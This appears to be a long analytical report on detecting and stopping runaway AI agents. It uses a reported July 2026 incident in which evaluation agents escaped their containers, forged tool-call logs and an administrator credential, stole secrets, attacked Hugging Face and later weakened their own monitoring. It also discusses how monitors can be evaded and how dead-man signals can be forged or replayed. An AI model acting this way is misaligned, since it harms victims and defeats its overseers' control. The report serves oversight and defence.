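A developer that runs a model on its own machines can see signals that nobody else can. One is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and raise an alarm if it contains a plan to break the rules.

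Such a monitor would have had plenty of evidence to find in July. OpenAI writes that the models reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the software that graded them. METR found that the agents worked hard to disguise their recorded actions, because they wrongly believed that a grader would read them, but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

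METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have learned to be unconcerned about graders reading them. If so, the signal is fragile, because a model that has information about the monitor, or that was penalised in training for suspicious reasoning, might write harmless text and act differently. In July, OpenAI had also focused its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding work and monitored research runs such as these less closely.

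Activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output, are another internal signal. An agent can't falsify them simply by writing a misleading sentence, but they are hard to interpret. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues explain that networks compress many overlapping concepts into the same neurons, so looking at individual neurons doesn't reveal what the model represents. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

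The developer can also log an agent's tool calls, the commands through which it runs programs or opens websites. These logs record what the agent does regardless of what it writes in its reasoning, but an agent can forge them. METR found forged tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents had broken out of their containers, the isolated environments where their commands ran, and replaced part of the software that executed those commands. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

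All the forgeries METR noticed were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. METR could not rule out that it had missed more careful ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those monitors use different records from the transcripts METR received.

OpenAI got the alert that finally led to a stop from records of who logs in and which permissions they use. But an agent with a stolen or forged credential appears in these records as a legitimate user. On 13 July, agents forged an administrator credential that Artifactory accepted, and the alert came six days later. To catch this, a monitor has to notice that an account is behaving unlike its owner, which requires a good record of normal behaviour.

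Normal behaviour is especially hard to define in a hacking test. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities. A network scan by an accounting program would be alarming, but responders may have seen nothing unusual in one they had traced to agents whose task was to attack software.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud or data-centre operator can measure from outside the machines how much data enters and leaves, where the data goes, how busy the chips are and how much power they draw. An agent confined to a rented server can't edit these measurements without also breaking into the operator's systems. But the operator usually can't read encrypted traffic and doesn't know what its customer intended the agent to do.

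An agent can also make its traffic look ordinary. In the July attack, according to noze, the agents sent commands and stolen data through well-known public services. An alarm for connections to disreputable websites would not have gone off. Hugging Face's logs contained much of the traffic, but it was encoded, and a simple search recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

Traffic volume is no more dependable. One private file the agents downloaded in July was 731 megabytes, which takes about six seconds to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The small firm's rule from the earlier example would not have fired, because it needs several minutes of heavy traffic.

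Chip and power use are harder to disguise, because a model can't run without computing. But measuring them doesn't show whether a task is permitted. The ExploitGym agents ran on computers that OpenAI had assigned to them, so their consumption would have looked like that of any large test. These measurements would be more useful for finding a copied model on machines that are supposed to be idle. In the July incident, the closest thing to a warning from resource use was the outage on 4 July, and agents that put less load on Artifactory might not have caused an outage.

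A provider can also miss an intrusion because its equipment is working properly. The agents took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal said the agent had accessed its systems. OpenAI later said the agents had compromised only the customer's container, and Modal confirmed that its platform and the isolation between customers had held. According to METR, Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to have the agents locked out.

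### What the victim can see

A victim doesn't need to understand an AI system to notice that someone has entered its network. The victim has its own logs, which the agents can't reach until they have broken in. But its evidence begins when the attack does, and by then the developer has already failed to contain the system.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the intrusion to an AI model that separates real threats from everyday noise in security data. The company flagged the intrusion by correlating signals from that data. According to noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the company didn't raise their severity as it should have, and nobody connected them in time. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day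 of the week.

The company then had to interpret more than 17,000 recorded events, including decoy activity. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, ran it on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of days.

Even so, Hugging Face couldn't tell whose system was attacking it. Its notice of 16 July leaves open whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. Hugging Face therefore couldn't ask the developer to stop the agents, and OpenAI, which could have stopped them, didn't recognise its own models in the notice. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which linked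 the attack to OpenAI, had already appeared in its investigation.

### Outside evaluators and governments

Outside evaluators can examine a developer's records without having built the system. METR and Redwood received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. But they agreed to investigate on 29 July, 16 days after the intrusion ended, so their work could explain the incident but not help stop it. To serve as monitors, evaluators would need continuous access while a system was running.

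They also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. They could request data but not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the model that had led the attack. OpenAI set the dates they would cover, which excluded the 19 July break-in to its own infrastructure. It collected the message board data the day after that break-in, when agents already had enough access to alter it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the data to any important extent, but can't rule it out.

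The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that an attacking agent had acted maliciously when it submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

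Governments generally see even less, because they depend on what companies and victims report. Hugging Face informed law enforcement, and The Decoder reports that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. At that point, the FBI had a complaint about an unknown attacker. An authority that received early reports from both companies might have matched them, but OpenAI didn't yet know it had anything to report.

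Officials can demand documents that a company wouldn't volunteer, but they usually do so after the incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. If an agent has altered a company's logs, investigators who subpoena them get the altered version. Officials may also struggle to interpret what they receive. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran two crisis simulations and found a considerable gap in knowledge about what a loss of control would involve.

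### Would newer monitoring have raised the alarm?

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and evaluation runs. It claims that its current system would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That puts the alert no later than the early morning of 10 July, at least nine days before the one that led to the stop. The company also tested a second model that reviews risky commands before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

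Both results are plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But a known incident is easier to detect than a new one. OpenAI's researchers knew what had happened when they searched the old records, and the company acknowledges that hindsight helped it recognise this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen.

The claim also doesn't include a false alarm rate. METR estimates that tens of thousands of agents were launched in these tests, and all of them had been told to attack software. A monitor that flagged every suspicious line of reasoning would have caught the attack on Hugging Face, but that alert might have been lost among thousands of others.

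Old transcripts also can't show how agents would have behaved with the monitor in place. If the monitor had blocked some actions or penalised them in training, later agents might have hidden their plans better. People would still have had to act on an alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But on 27 June, the responders correctly traced the activity to its source and still let the test run.

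## How certain must one be before firing?

On 27 June, the responders let a test run after an alarm. Whether that is a sound choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one run in 10,000 leads to a loss of control, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these cases but also raises an alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless runs. In a million runs, it would catch 90 of the 100 losses of control and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,090 alarms, or about 8 per cent, would be real.

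This monitor is good, but most of its alarms are false because even a tiny error rate adds up over so many harmless runs. An alarm raises the probability that something is wrong about 800-fold, from 0.01 per cent to about 8 per cent.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the event is before anyone looks at the evidence. If one run in 100 went wrong, 90 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The July tests may have been closer to this case, since about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the attack. But a hacking test also contains more harmless activity that looks like an attack, so the monitor's false-alarm rate would be higher.

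Outsiders can't work out the base rate of unauthorised actions by models at OpenAI. In an open letter to the company's chief executive, the American congressman Greg Casar (2026) listed questions the company had left unanswered, including how often in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised boundary.

More is public about the alarms themselves. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task). About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking the model, and none reached the highest level. Even if all of these alerts were false, the false alarm rate would be at most one in 10,000, a tenth of the rate assumed above. At that rate, if the monitor caught 90 per cent of real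 cases, nearly half of all alarms would be real.

The catch rate is the more doubtful number. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but this covers only misbehaviour that an employee noticed. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, half of the attacks got past the monitor all ten times, and it caught only eight every time. At a catch rate of 50 per cent, fewer than 5 per cent of the alarms in the original example would be real, and half of all losses of control would raise no alarm.

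A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. If it were as accurate as the original monitor, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and only one of the 1,000 false ones, so almost 99 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real. OpenAI's newer monitoring also works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which need more computing power and examine the agent's actions and reasoning. But if an agent has forged a log that both stages rely on, the second stage adds little.

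### The firing threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *F* the cost of a false stop and *M* the cost of a miss. Stopping costs *F* if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Carrying on costs *M* if the alarm is real, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Stopping is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is above the threshold

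*p*\* = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a miss would cost $1 billion. If pausing one run costs $1 million, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, and an alarm with an 8.3 per cent chance of being real is far above it. If the only way to stop the system is to shut down a whole service at a cost of $100 million, the threshold is 9.1 per cent, and the same alarm isn't quite enough, because carrying on would cost $83 million on average and stopping would cost $92 million.

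Nobody can estimate these costs precisely enough to trust such a narrow margin. If a miss cost $2 billion, the threshold for the whole service would fall to 4.8 per cent and the alarm would justify a shutdown. The case for pausing one run is much more robust, because it holds as long as a miss costs at least about $11 million.

The formula holds only if a stop prevents the entire loss. If it prevents only a share *s*, because the agent has already done some of the damage, the threshold becomes *F* / (*F* + *s* × *M*). For the whole service, the threshold rises to 17 per cent when half the damage is done, and it approaches 100 per cent as *s* approaches zero. Waiting for better evidence can therefore make firing harder to justify, because the threshold may rise faster than the probability.

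The formula also gives little guidance when the stakes are extreme. If a miss would cost $1 trillion, the threshold for the $100 million shutdown is 0.01 per cent, the same as the base rate, so stopping would be worthwhile before the monitor had raised any alarm. Someone who believes the stakes are that high has a reason not to run the system in the first place, even with a better trigger.

OpenAI's response to the July incident gives some idea of how much a stop disrupts and costs. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed these workloads one by one before letting them resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.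 It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Experts cited in Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million.

That alarm was real, but a false one can have some of the same consequences. Halting a run takes moments, but convincing everyone that it is safe to restart can take weeks. A company that can restart quickly has a lower *F* and can justify stopping on weaker evidence.

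### How long detection takes

The longer a monitor watches a running agent, the better its evidence becomes. Its observations follow one pattern while people have control and another after they lose it, at a moment nobody knows in advance. The monitor has to detect this change as early as possible without raising false alarms too often, a problem statisticians call quickest change detection.

A standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running score. For each observation, it divides the probability of seeing that observation after a loss of control by the probability of seeing it in normal operation, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to the score. Suspicious observations raise the score and ordinary ones lower it, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a limit.

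The limit depends on γ, the average number of observations between false alarms that the operator is willing to accept. A limit of ln(γ), the natural logarithm of γ, is high enough. After control is lost, each observation raises the score by an average of *D*, which measures how strongly one observation distinguishes control from its loss. The average delay is therefore roughly

ln(γ) / *D*.

For γ = 1,000,000, ln(γ) is 13.8. Detection then takes about 28 observations if *D* is 0.5 and about 1,380 if *D* is 0.01. At one observation a minute, that is half an hour in the first case and 23 hours in the second.

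The small firm's cloud provider, for example, could check every minute whether the server has contacted an unfamiliar address. Suppose this happens in 1 per cent of minutes normally and in 20 per cent when the agent is out of control. Each minute with a contact adds 3.0 to the score and each minute without one subtracts 0.21, so *D* is 0.2 × 3.0 − 0.8 × 0.21, or about 0.43. Detection takes 32 minutes on average. If the agent limited these contacts to 2 per cent of minutes, *D* would fall to 0.004 and detection would take more than two days. At exactly 1 per cent, *D* would be zero and the provider could never detect the agent from this signal.

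Imitating normal behaviour limits what an agent can do, because one that rarely contacts new addresses also gets less done through them. The best signals are therefore those an agent can't disguise without giving up what it is trying to do.

With a γ of a million minutes, one server gives a false alarm about once every two years, but a provider that watches 10,000 servers gets one every 100 minutes. To get only one every two years across all of them, the provider needs a γ of 10 billion minutes. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, this adds only 18 minutes when the signal is strong (*D* = 0.5), but more than 15 hours when it is weak (*D* = 0.01).

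The formula gives an average for a monitor whose designers know how an agent behaves both normally and after they lose control of it. In practice, designers can measure normal behaviour but have to guess what the agent will do once it is out of control. A wrong guess slows or prevents detection.

*D* can also fall when the model isn't trying to disguise anything. The Stack reports that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, reveals less about the model's misbehaviour. It is often shorter, and more often empty or nearly empty. This change accompanies the model's growing ability to do tasks without first reasoning in words.

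This makes OpenAI's other figures harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regards Astra as better aligned, which may be right. But to the extent that the flags depended on the model's reasoning, there would also be fewer of them if that reasoning revealed less.

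### Stopping before the system is out of reach

However good the evidence, a stop works only if the stopping time is short enough:

detection + decision + execution < time the system needs to get out of reach.

In the earlier example, the small firm took 16 minutes to stop its agent, assuming 5 minutes for detection, and copying the weights took 19. If detection takes 32 minutes, as with the check on unfamiliar addresses, stopping the agent takes 43 minutes, and the copy finishes well before then. Making the decision automatic would save 10 minutes, which isn't enough. Adding a second, independent signal of the same strength would double *D* and save 16 minutes, reducing the total to 27. Doing both would reduce it to 17, which is fast enough to stop the copy.

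Slowing the agent down is easier. If the provider caps the server's outgoing connection at 100 megabits per second, copying the weights takes more than three hours, so the original 43 minutes are more than enough. The cap slows the copying even if no one detects anything.

A trigger that waits for evidence will be too slow to stop an agent that needs to send only a few bytes. The agent can post a stolen password on a public website in a second. The operator has to keep passwords like this away from the agent, or make sure they can be cancelled quickly.

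### Graduated responses

An operator whose only option is a full shutdown has to choose between stopping too often and stopping too late. If the operator has several responses of different severity, each has its own *F* and therefore its own threshold. In the table, a miss is assumed to cost $1 billion, and the costs of the responses are invented.

| Response | Cost of a false stop | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
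| Cut one run's internet access | $50,000 | 0.005% |
| Pause one run | $1 million | 0.1% |
| Pause every run of the same test | $10 million | 1% |
| Stop the whole service | $100 million | 9.1% |

The base rate of 0.01 per cent exceeds the threshold for cutting internet access, so on these figures the operator should withhold access from the start. An alarm with an 8 per cent chance of being real justifies pausing that run and all others in the same test. If an independent check confirms the alarm, the operator should also stop the service.

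Companies have begun to build such steps. OpenAI has a monitor for long-running sessions that can pause a single session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or task. For training, it plans thresholds for deciding whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next run.

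A mild response may prevent much less than the full loss. Pausing one of the 700 agents that joined the July attack would have achieved little, because the others shared its discoveries. It might also have warned them, since agents that share a message board can notice when one stops posting. When agents cooperate, the smallest useful response may be to pause the whole group. If a response lets the user decide whether to continue, and more than nine alarms in ten are false, users may get into the habit of pressing "continue".

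### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule of pausing an activity by default after a serious security alarm. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

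This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, rather than on whoever wants to stop, as it was on 27 June. On the figures above, if staff could clear none of the alarms in time, they would pause about eleven harmless runs for every dangerous one. At $1 million each, those pauses would cost much less than missing the dangerous run.

The monitoring is mandatory for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The rule thus applied mainly to OpenAI's own research, where a false stop delays the company but wouldn't disrupt, say, a hospital. This is partly why such a low threshold is tolerable.

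OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. In the example, monitoring one run prevents $90,000 in losses on average and causes about $1,000 worth of false stops. An overhead of 20 per cent would therefore pay for itself on runs that cost up to about $445,000. For more expensive runs, the risk or the possible damage would have to be greater to justify monitoring on these grounds alone.

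The rule would probably have helped on 19 July. Staff would have had 30 minutes to clear the alert, and the agents didn't read the company's secrets until more than two hours after that.

The rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because staff could still have concluded that the alarm was false if the agents were doing roughly what the hacking test required. To prevent this, the rule would have to define a false alarm as one in which no agent crossed the boundary, whatever its task was.

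The rule is also slow compared with how fast a computer can act. The alert target runs from when the monitoring system detects the activity, which may be well after the activity began, and the full hour can then pass before the pause. In an hour, an agent with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send 450 gigabytes, more than three copies of the small firm's model.

Staff are instructed to pause by default, but the pause was not yet automatic. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of late August that it was still working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page. Until that exists, the agents keep running when a page goes unanswered.

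### Automatic or human decision

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal but gives no date. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), the company also told House Democrats Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were developing such capabilities, in a letter that Casar's reply dates to 31 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out that, for now, the process still depends on people.

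Whether a human review is worth the delay depends on the size of the stop. Suppose a 30-minute review clears 90 per cent of false alarms and never clears a real one. If an alarm has an 8 per cent chance of being real, reviewing it before pausing a single run saves about $830,000 on average, so the review is worthwhile only if a real incident would do less than $10 million of extra damage in those 30 minutes. Reviewing the same alarm before stopping the whole service saves about $83 million on average, so the review is worthwhile unless the delay would forfeit nearly all of the $1 billion.

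Reviewers also make mistakes. If they dismiss one real alarm in five, the average cost is about $17 million, twenty times what the review saves on a single run. For small stops that are easy to reverse, it is better to pause automatically first and then let people decide whether to restart. A human review before stopping the whole service is still worth its cost on these figures, provided the system can't get out of reach during the review.

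Much of the harm from stopping a service falls on its customers. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records would have to go back to reading them in full. A bank that uses agents to screen payments for fraud would have to hold the payments or let them through unchecked. If many hospitals and banks depend on the same model, they all lose it at once and can't easily switch to a neighbour's system.

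Unnecessary shutdowns and misses often harm outsiders, as a miss harmed Hugging Face in July. A provider that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate both *F* and *M*. Underestimating *F* makes it stop too readily, and underestimating *M* makes it stop too rarely. These errors needn't cancel out, so the people who set the threshold should estimate both costs for everyone affected.

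Preparation can also lower the threshold, because a false stop does less harm if customers such as hospitals keep an older model or a manual procedure ready and practise switching to it. Cutting the cost of a service shutdown from $100 million to $50 million would lower the threshold from 9.1 to 4.8 per cent, and the 8 per cent alarm would then justify a shutdown.

An automatic stop doesn't have to wait for a human decision, but it still needs an alarm. If monitoring is disabled, a trigger that waits for an alert receives none, just as it would if the system were behaving well. The Korea Times reports that, besides the two October cases in which agents weakened their own monitoring, OpenAI said it had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

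## How does a dead-man switch work, and what must its signal prove?

As the small firm's example showed, cutting the line disables a kill switch but sets off a dead-man switch. A runaway agent therefore can't keep itself running by blocking messages, because it needs to keep receiving valid ones. Forging those messages is far harder than blocking them if each carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

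A dead-man switch also works where no shutdown command can get through. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location. An earlier paper, *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021), proposed a switch in every computer that would fire on a radio broadcast, on an internet message or when a regular "All-OK" signal failed to arrive. *Provably safe systems* (2023) suggested making AI systems depend on digital tokens that soon expire, so that the issuer could shut down all the systems by issuing no more tokens. The paper compares this to breeding dangerous bacteria that need a rare chemical and die if they escape the laboratory.

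### From the train pedal to the watchdog timer

Railways have used dead-man switches for more than a century. The German version is called Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung* (safety driving circuit). In its common form, the driver holds down a pedal or button for 30 seconds and must then briefly release it. If the driver doesn't, a warning light comes on, an alarm sounds for a few seconds, and then the train stops automatically.

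The driver has to release the pedal periodically because steady pressure proves only that something heavy is resting on it. In 2003, a train driver south of Sydney died of a heart attack at the controls. His slumped body held down a pedal that didn't have to be released, and the train crashed.

Even regularly releasing the pedal may not prove that the driver is awake. After serious accidents in which drivers had fallen asleep but the pedal was somehow still being worked, East Germany's railway introduced a light that came on at random times and distances, which the driver had to acknowledge by pressing a button. This is harder to do out of habit, but a driver who responds to the light may still miss a red signal on the track. German railways have separate equipment to deal with missed signals.

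Computers have a similar device, the watchdog timer, which restarts a processor if its program stops sending a regular signal. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, traces the timer's development through three designs. The simplest accepts any signal that arrives before the deadline, so a program stuck in a loop can satisfy it if the loop includes the instruction that sends the signal. A windowed watchdog also rejects signals that arrive too early. A challenge-response watchdog sends the program a challenge and requires the correct response.

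Texas Instruments (2024) describes a watchdog of this last kind in a chip for vehicle electronics. The processor reads a question, calculates a four-byte answer and sends back each byte in the right order and at the right time. A crashed program is very unlikely to do this by accident. Texas Instruments (2022) describes another chip, in which the question changes after each correct answer. The question is based on a four-bit number with only 16 possible values, so a program could store all the answers. This is enough to detect faults, but a switch meant to stop a capable agent needs questions whose answers the agent can't prepare in advance.

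### Permissions that expire

A dead-man switch can also be a permission that expires. Engineers call this a lease in distributed computing, where many machines work together over a network. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea to keep copies of files up to date. When a computer fetches a file from a server, it also gets a lease, say for 10 seconds. During that time it can use its copy without asking, and the server won't let anyone change the file without the computer's approval. Once the lease expires, the computer must check with the server before using the copy again.

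If the computer crashes or the network fails, the server can't get that approval. But it only has to wait until its clock shows that the lease has expired. It can then assume, without any message from the computer, that the computer is no longer relying on the old copy.

The same reasoning makes leases attractive for stopping AI agents. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent that needs extra access gets it for at most 60 minutes to read data and 20 minutes to change it. The issuer withdraws the access when the lease expires, whether or not the agent cooperates. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) requires a valid lease for every protected action and doesn't let an agent combine two leases to justify an action that neither allows.

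Leases need reliable clocks. A computer whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease that the server considers expired. Gray and Cheriton also assume that machines may crash or lose messages but don't misbehave in arbitrary ways (Byzantine failure). An agent with control of its own machine could set back the clock or ignore the expiry date. Whatever checks the lease must therefore be outside the agent's control, such as the server that holds the data or a chip that needs a licence to compute.

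### Late signals and missing signals

A device that stops a system when a signal goes missing needs a limit on how long it will wait for that signal. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, set out two properties that a detector of crashed programs should have. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed program. Accuracy, in its strongest form, means that it never suspects a program that is still working.

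A detector can be complete by suspecting every sender, or accurate by suspecting none, but it cannot be both if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. However long it waits for a missing message, it cannot distinguish a crashed sender from a very slow one. *AllConcur* (2016) explains that regular heartbeats easily provide completeness, whereas accuracy is probabilistic and depends on how long messages usually take.

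*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for monitoring AI agents, sets this compromise at 2.5 heartbeat intervals. If a server receives nothing from an agent for that long, it marks the agent as unreachable. This wait allows for one lost heartbeat and some variation in delivery.

Chandra and Toueg describe a detector that waits longer each time it wrongly reports that a program has crashed. This is sensible for ordinary software but risky in a shutdown trigger. An agent that could delay a few heartbeats might cause a series of false alarms, each lengthening the time it could later run without permission. The time limit in a shutdown trigger should be fixed, or at least changeable only by people.

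Another approach is to shut down any program suspected of having crashed, even if the suspicion is wrong. Chandra and Toueg mention Isis, a system that did this. A dead-man switch for AI does much the same. It stops the system whenever the signal is missing, even if the operators are in full control and only their network connection is broken, so some stops will be unnecessary.

It also matters who sends the heartbeat. Under *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, the agent sends it, which helps find agents that have crashed. But a runaway agent is still running and can send perfect heartbeats. To detect a loss of control, the signal has to come from the people responsible and reach a device that can stop the agent. The device will notice whenever their signal ends, but it won't notice a loss of control during which the signal continues.

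### How long should a permission last?

Suppose an AI system needs a new permission every 12 hours and gets it just as the old one expires. If operators lose control at a random moment and no further renewals arrive, the system keeps running for up to 12 hours, and for 6 on average. With a 10-minute permission, it stops within 10 minutes, and after 5 on average. But any network outage longer than 10 minutes will also stop it, even if nothing else is wrong.

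The table shows what an agent could do in the average remaining time if it sent data at one gigabit per second or made 100 requests per second.

| Permission | Longest remaining time | Average remaining time | Data sent on average | Requests made on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours | 2,700 GB | 2.16 million |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 225 GB | 180,000 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 37.5 GB | 30,000 |

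The small firm's agent needs about 19 minutes to copy its 140 gigabytes of weights. A permission that expires after 10 minutes would stop it in time if renewals ended as soon as control was lost, but one that lasts 12 hours would almost certainly be too slow.

Renewing early makes outages less disruptive. If the operator renews a 12-hour permission every 6 hours, no outage shorter than 6 hours can stop the system. But the permission then always has between 6 and 12 hours left, so a runaway system continues for 9 hours on average, instead of the 6 it would average if the operator renewed only at expiry.

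A short permission is worth the extra false stops if they cost less than the losses it is expected to prevent. Suppose the network fails for more than 10 minutes once a month, but never for as long as 12 hours, and each false stop costs $1 million. A 10-minute permission then costs $12 million a year more than a 12-hour one. If it would prevent a $1 billion loss that the 12-hour permission would not, it is worth using when the chance of such a loss is above 1.2 per cent a year.

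Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a failed connection or deliver new licences by hand. This suits Petrie's main concern, the theft and unauthorised use of thousands of chips over a long period. Such licences would do little against an agent that can copy itself in minutes.

Much shorter permissions are technically feasible. If an operator stops an agent that has started subagents and given them credentials, the subagents can normally carry on until those credentials expire, which often takes an hour. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a system in which a subagent must attach a recent signed heartbeat from the main agent to each request. The service receiving the request checks the heartbeat's signature and age itself, without contacting a central server. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age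 of 30 seconds, subagents lose access within about 40 seconds of the last heartbeat.

Deochake tested this with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. After the main agent was stopped, agents with ordinary one-hour credentials made another 175 tool calls in 45 seconds and could have continued. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, an agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but the services rejected all ten attempts.

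In simulations where one heartbeat in ten was lost, services wrongly refused only 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests. Cutting the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10 raised this to 1.11 per cent. These simulations covered scattered losses, but an outage of several minutes would lock out every subagent. When a service's clock was 30 seconds behind, stopped agents kept their access for up to 70 seconds.

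A fast agent can do a lot in even a minute. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that an agent making 100 requests a second can make 6,000 unauthorised ones under a 60-second permission, and 600,000 if it is a hundred times faster. Parakhin therefore proposes limiting permissions by number of operations instead of time. If a permission covers 50 operations, the agent can carry out at most 50 more after the issuer withdraws it, however fast it works. But deleting a database may take only one operation, and an agent could save its remaining operations for months. Adding a time limit to the permission would at least prevent that delay.

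### What a heartbeat proves

All these calculations assume that renewals stop when the people responsible lose control. But a valid heartbeat proves only that someone or something with access to the key produced it. The signal can continue after they lose control in at least four ways.

**The AI holds the key.** An agent with the signing key can renew its own permission indefinitely. An agent could plausibly get the key, since OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud in July 2026. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) criticises the common practice of giving agents credentials that can be copied and used widely, and proposes keys that never leave secure hardware. Deochake also relies on such hardware. Anyone who does steal the main agent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats until the operator tells every service to stop accepting the key, which requires a working network, just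 as a kill switch does.

Secure hardware prevents the signing key from being copied, but it may still sign whatever an authorised program submits, so an agent that takes over this program doesn't need to steal the key. In Deochake's design, the main agent sends the heartbeats, so they continue until somebody notices a problem and stops it. Deochake says that the system doesn't detect misalignment and depends on outside monitoring for that. For a last-resort trigger, the signing hardware should be on a separate machine and require a physical action by a person, such as pressing a button.

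**The AI replays an old signal.** An agent that records a valid heartbeat may be able to resend it without ever having had the key. Deochake includes the time in each heartbeat, so a recording soon becomes useless, provided the clock is right. Petrie's design needs no clock, because the chip generates a random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a licence signed for that number. The nonce has 128 bits, so even if the issuer had signed 36 trillion licences, the chance that an old one would match a new nonce would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

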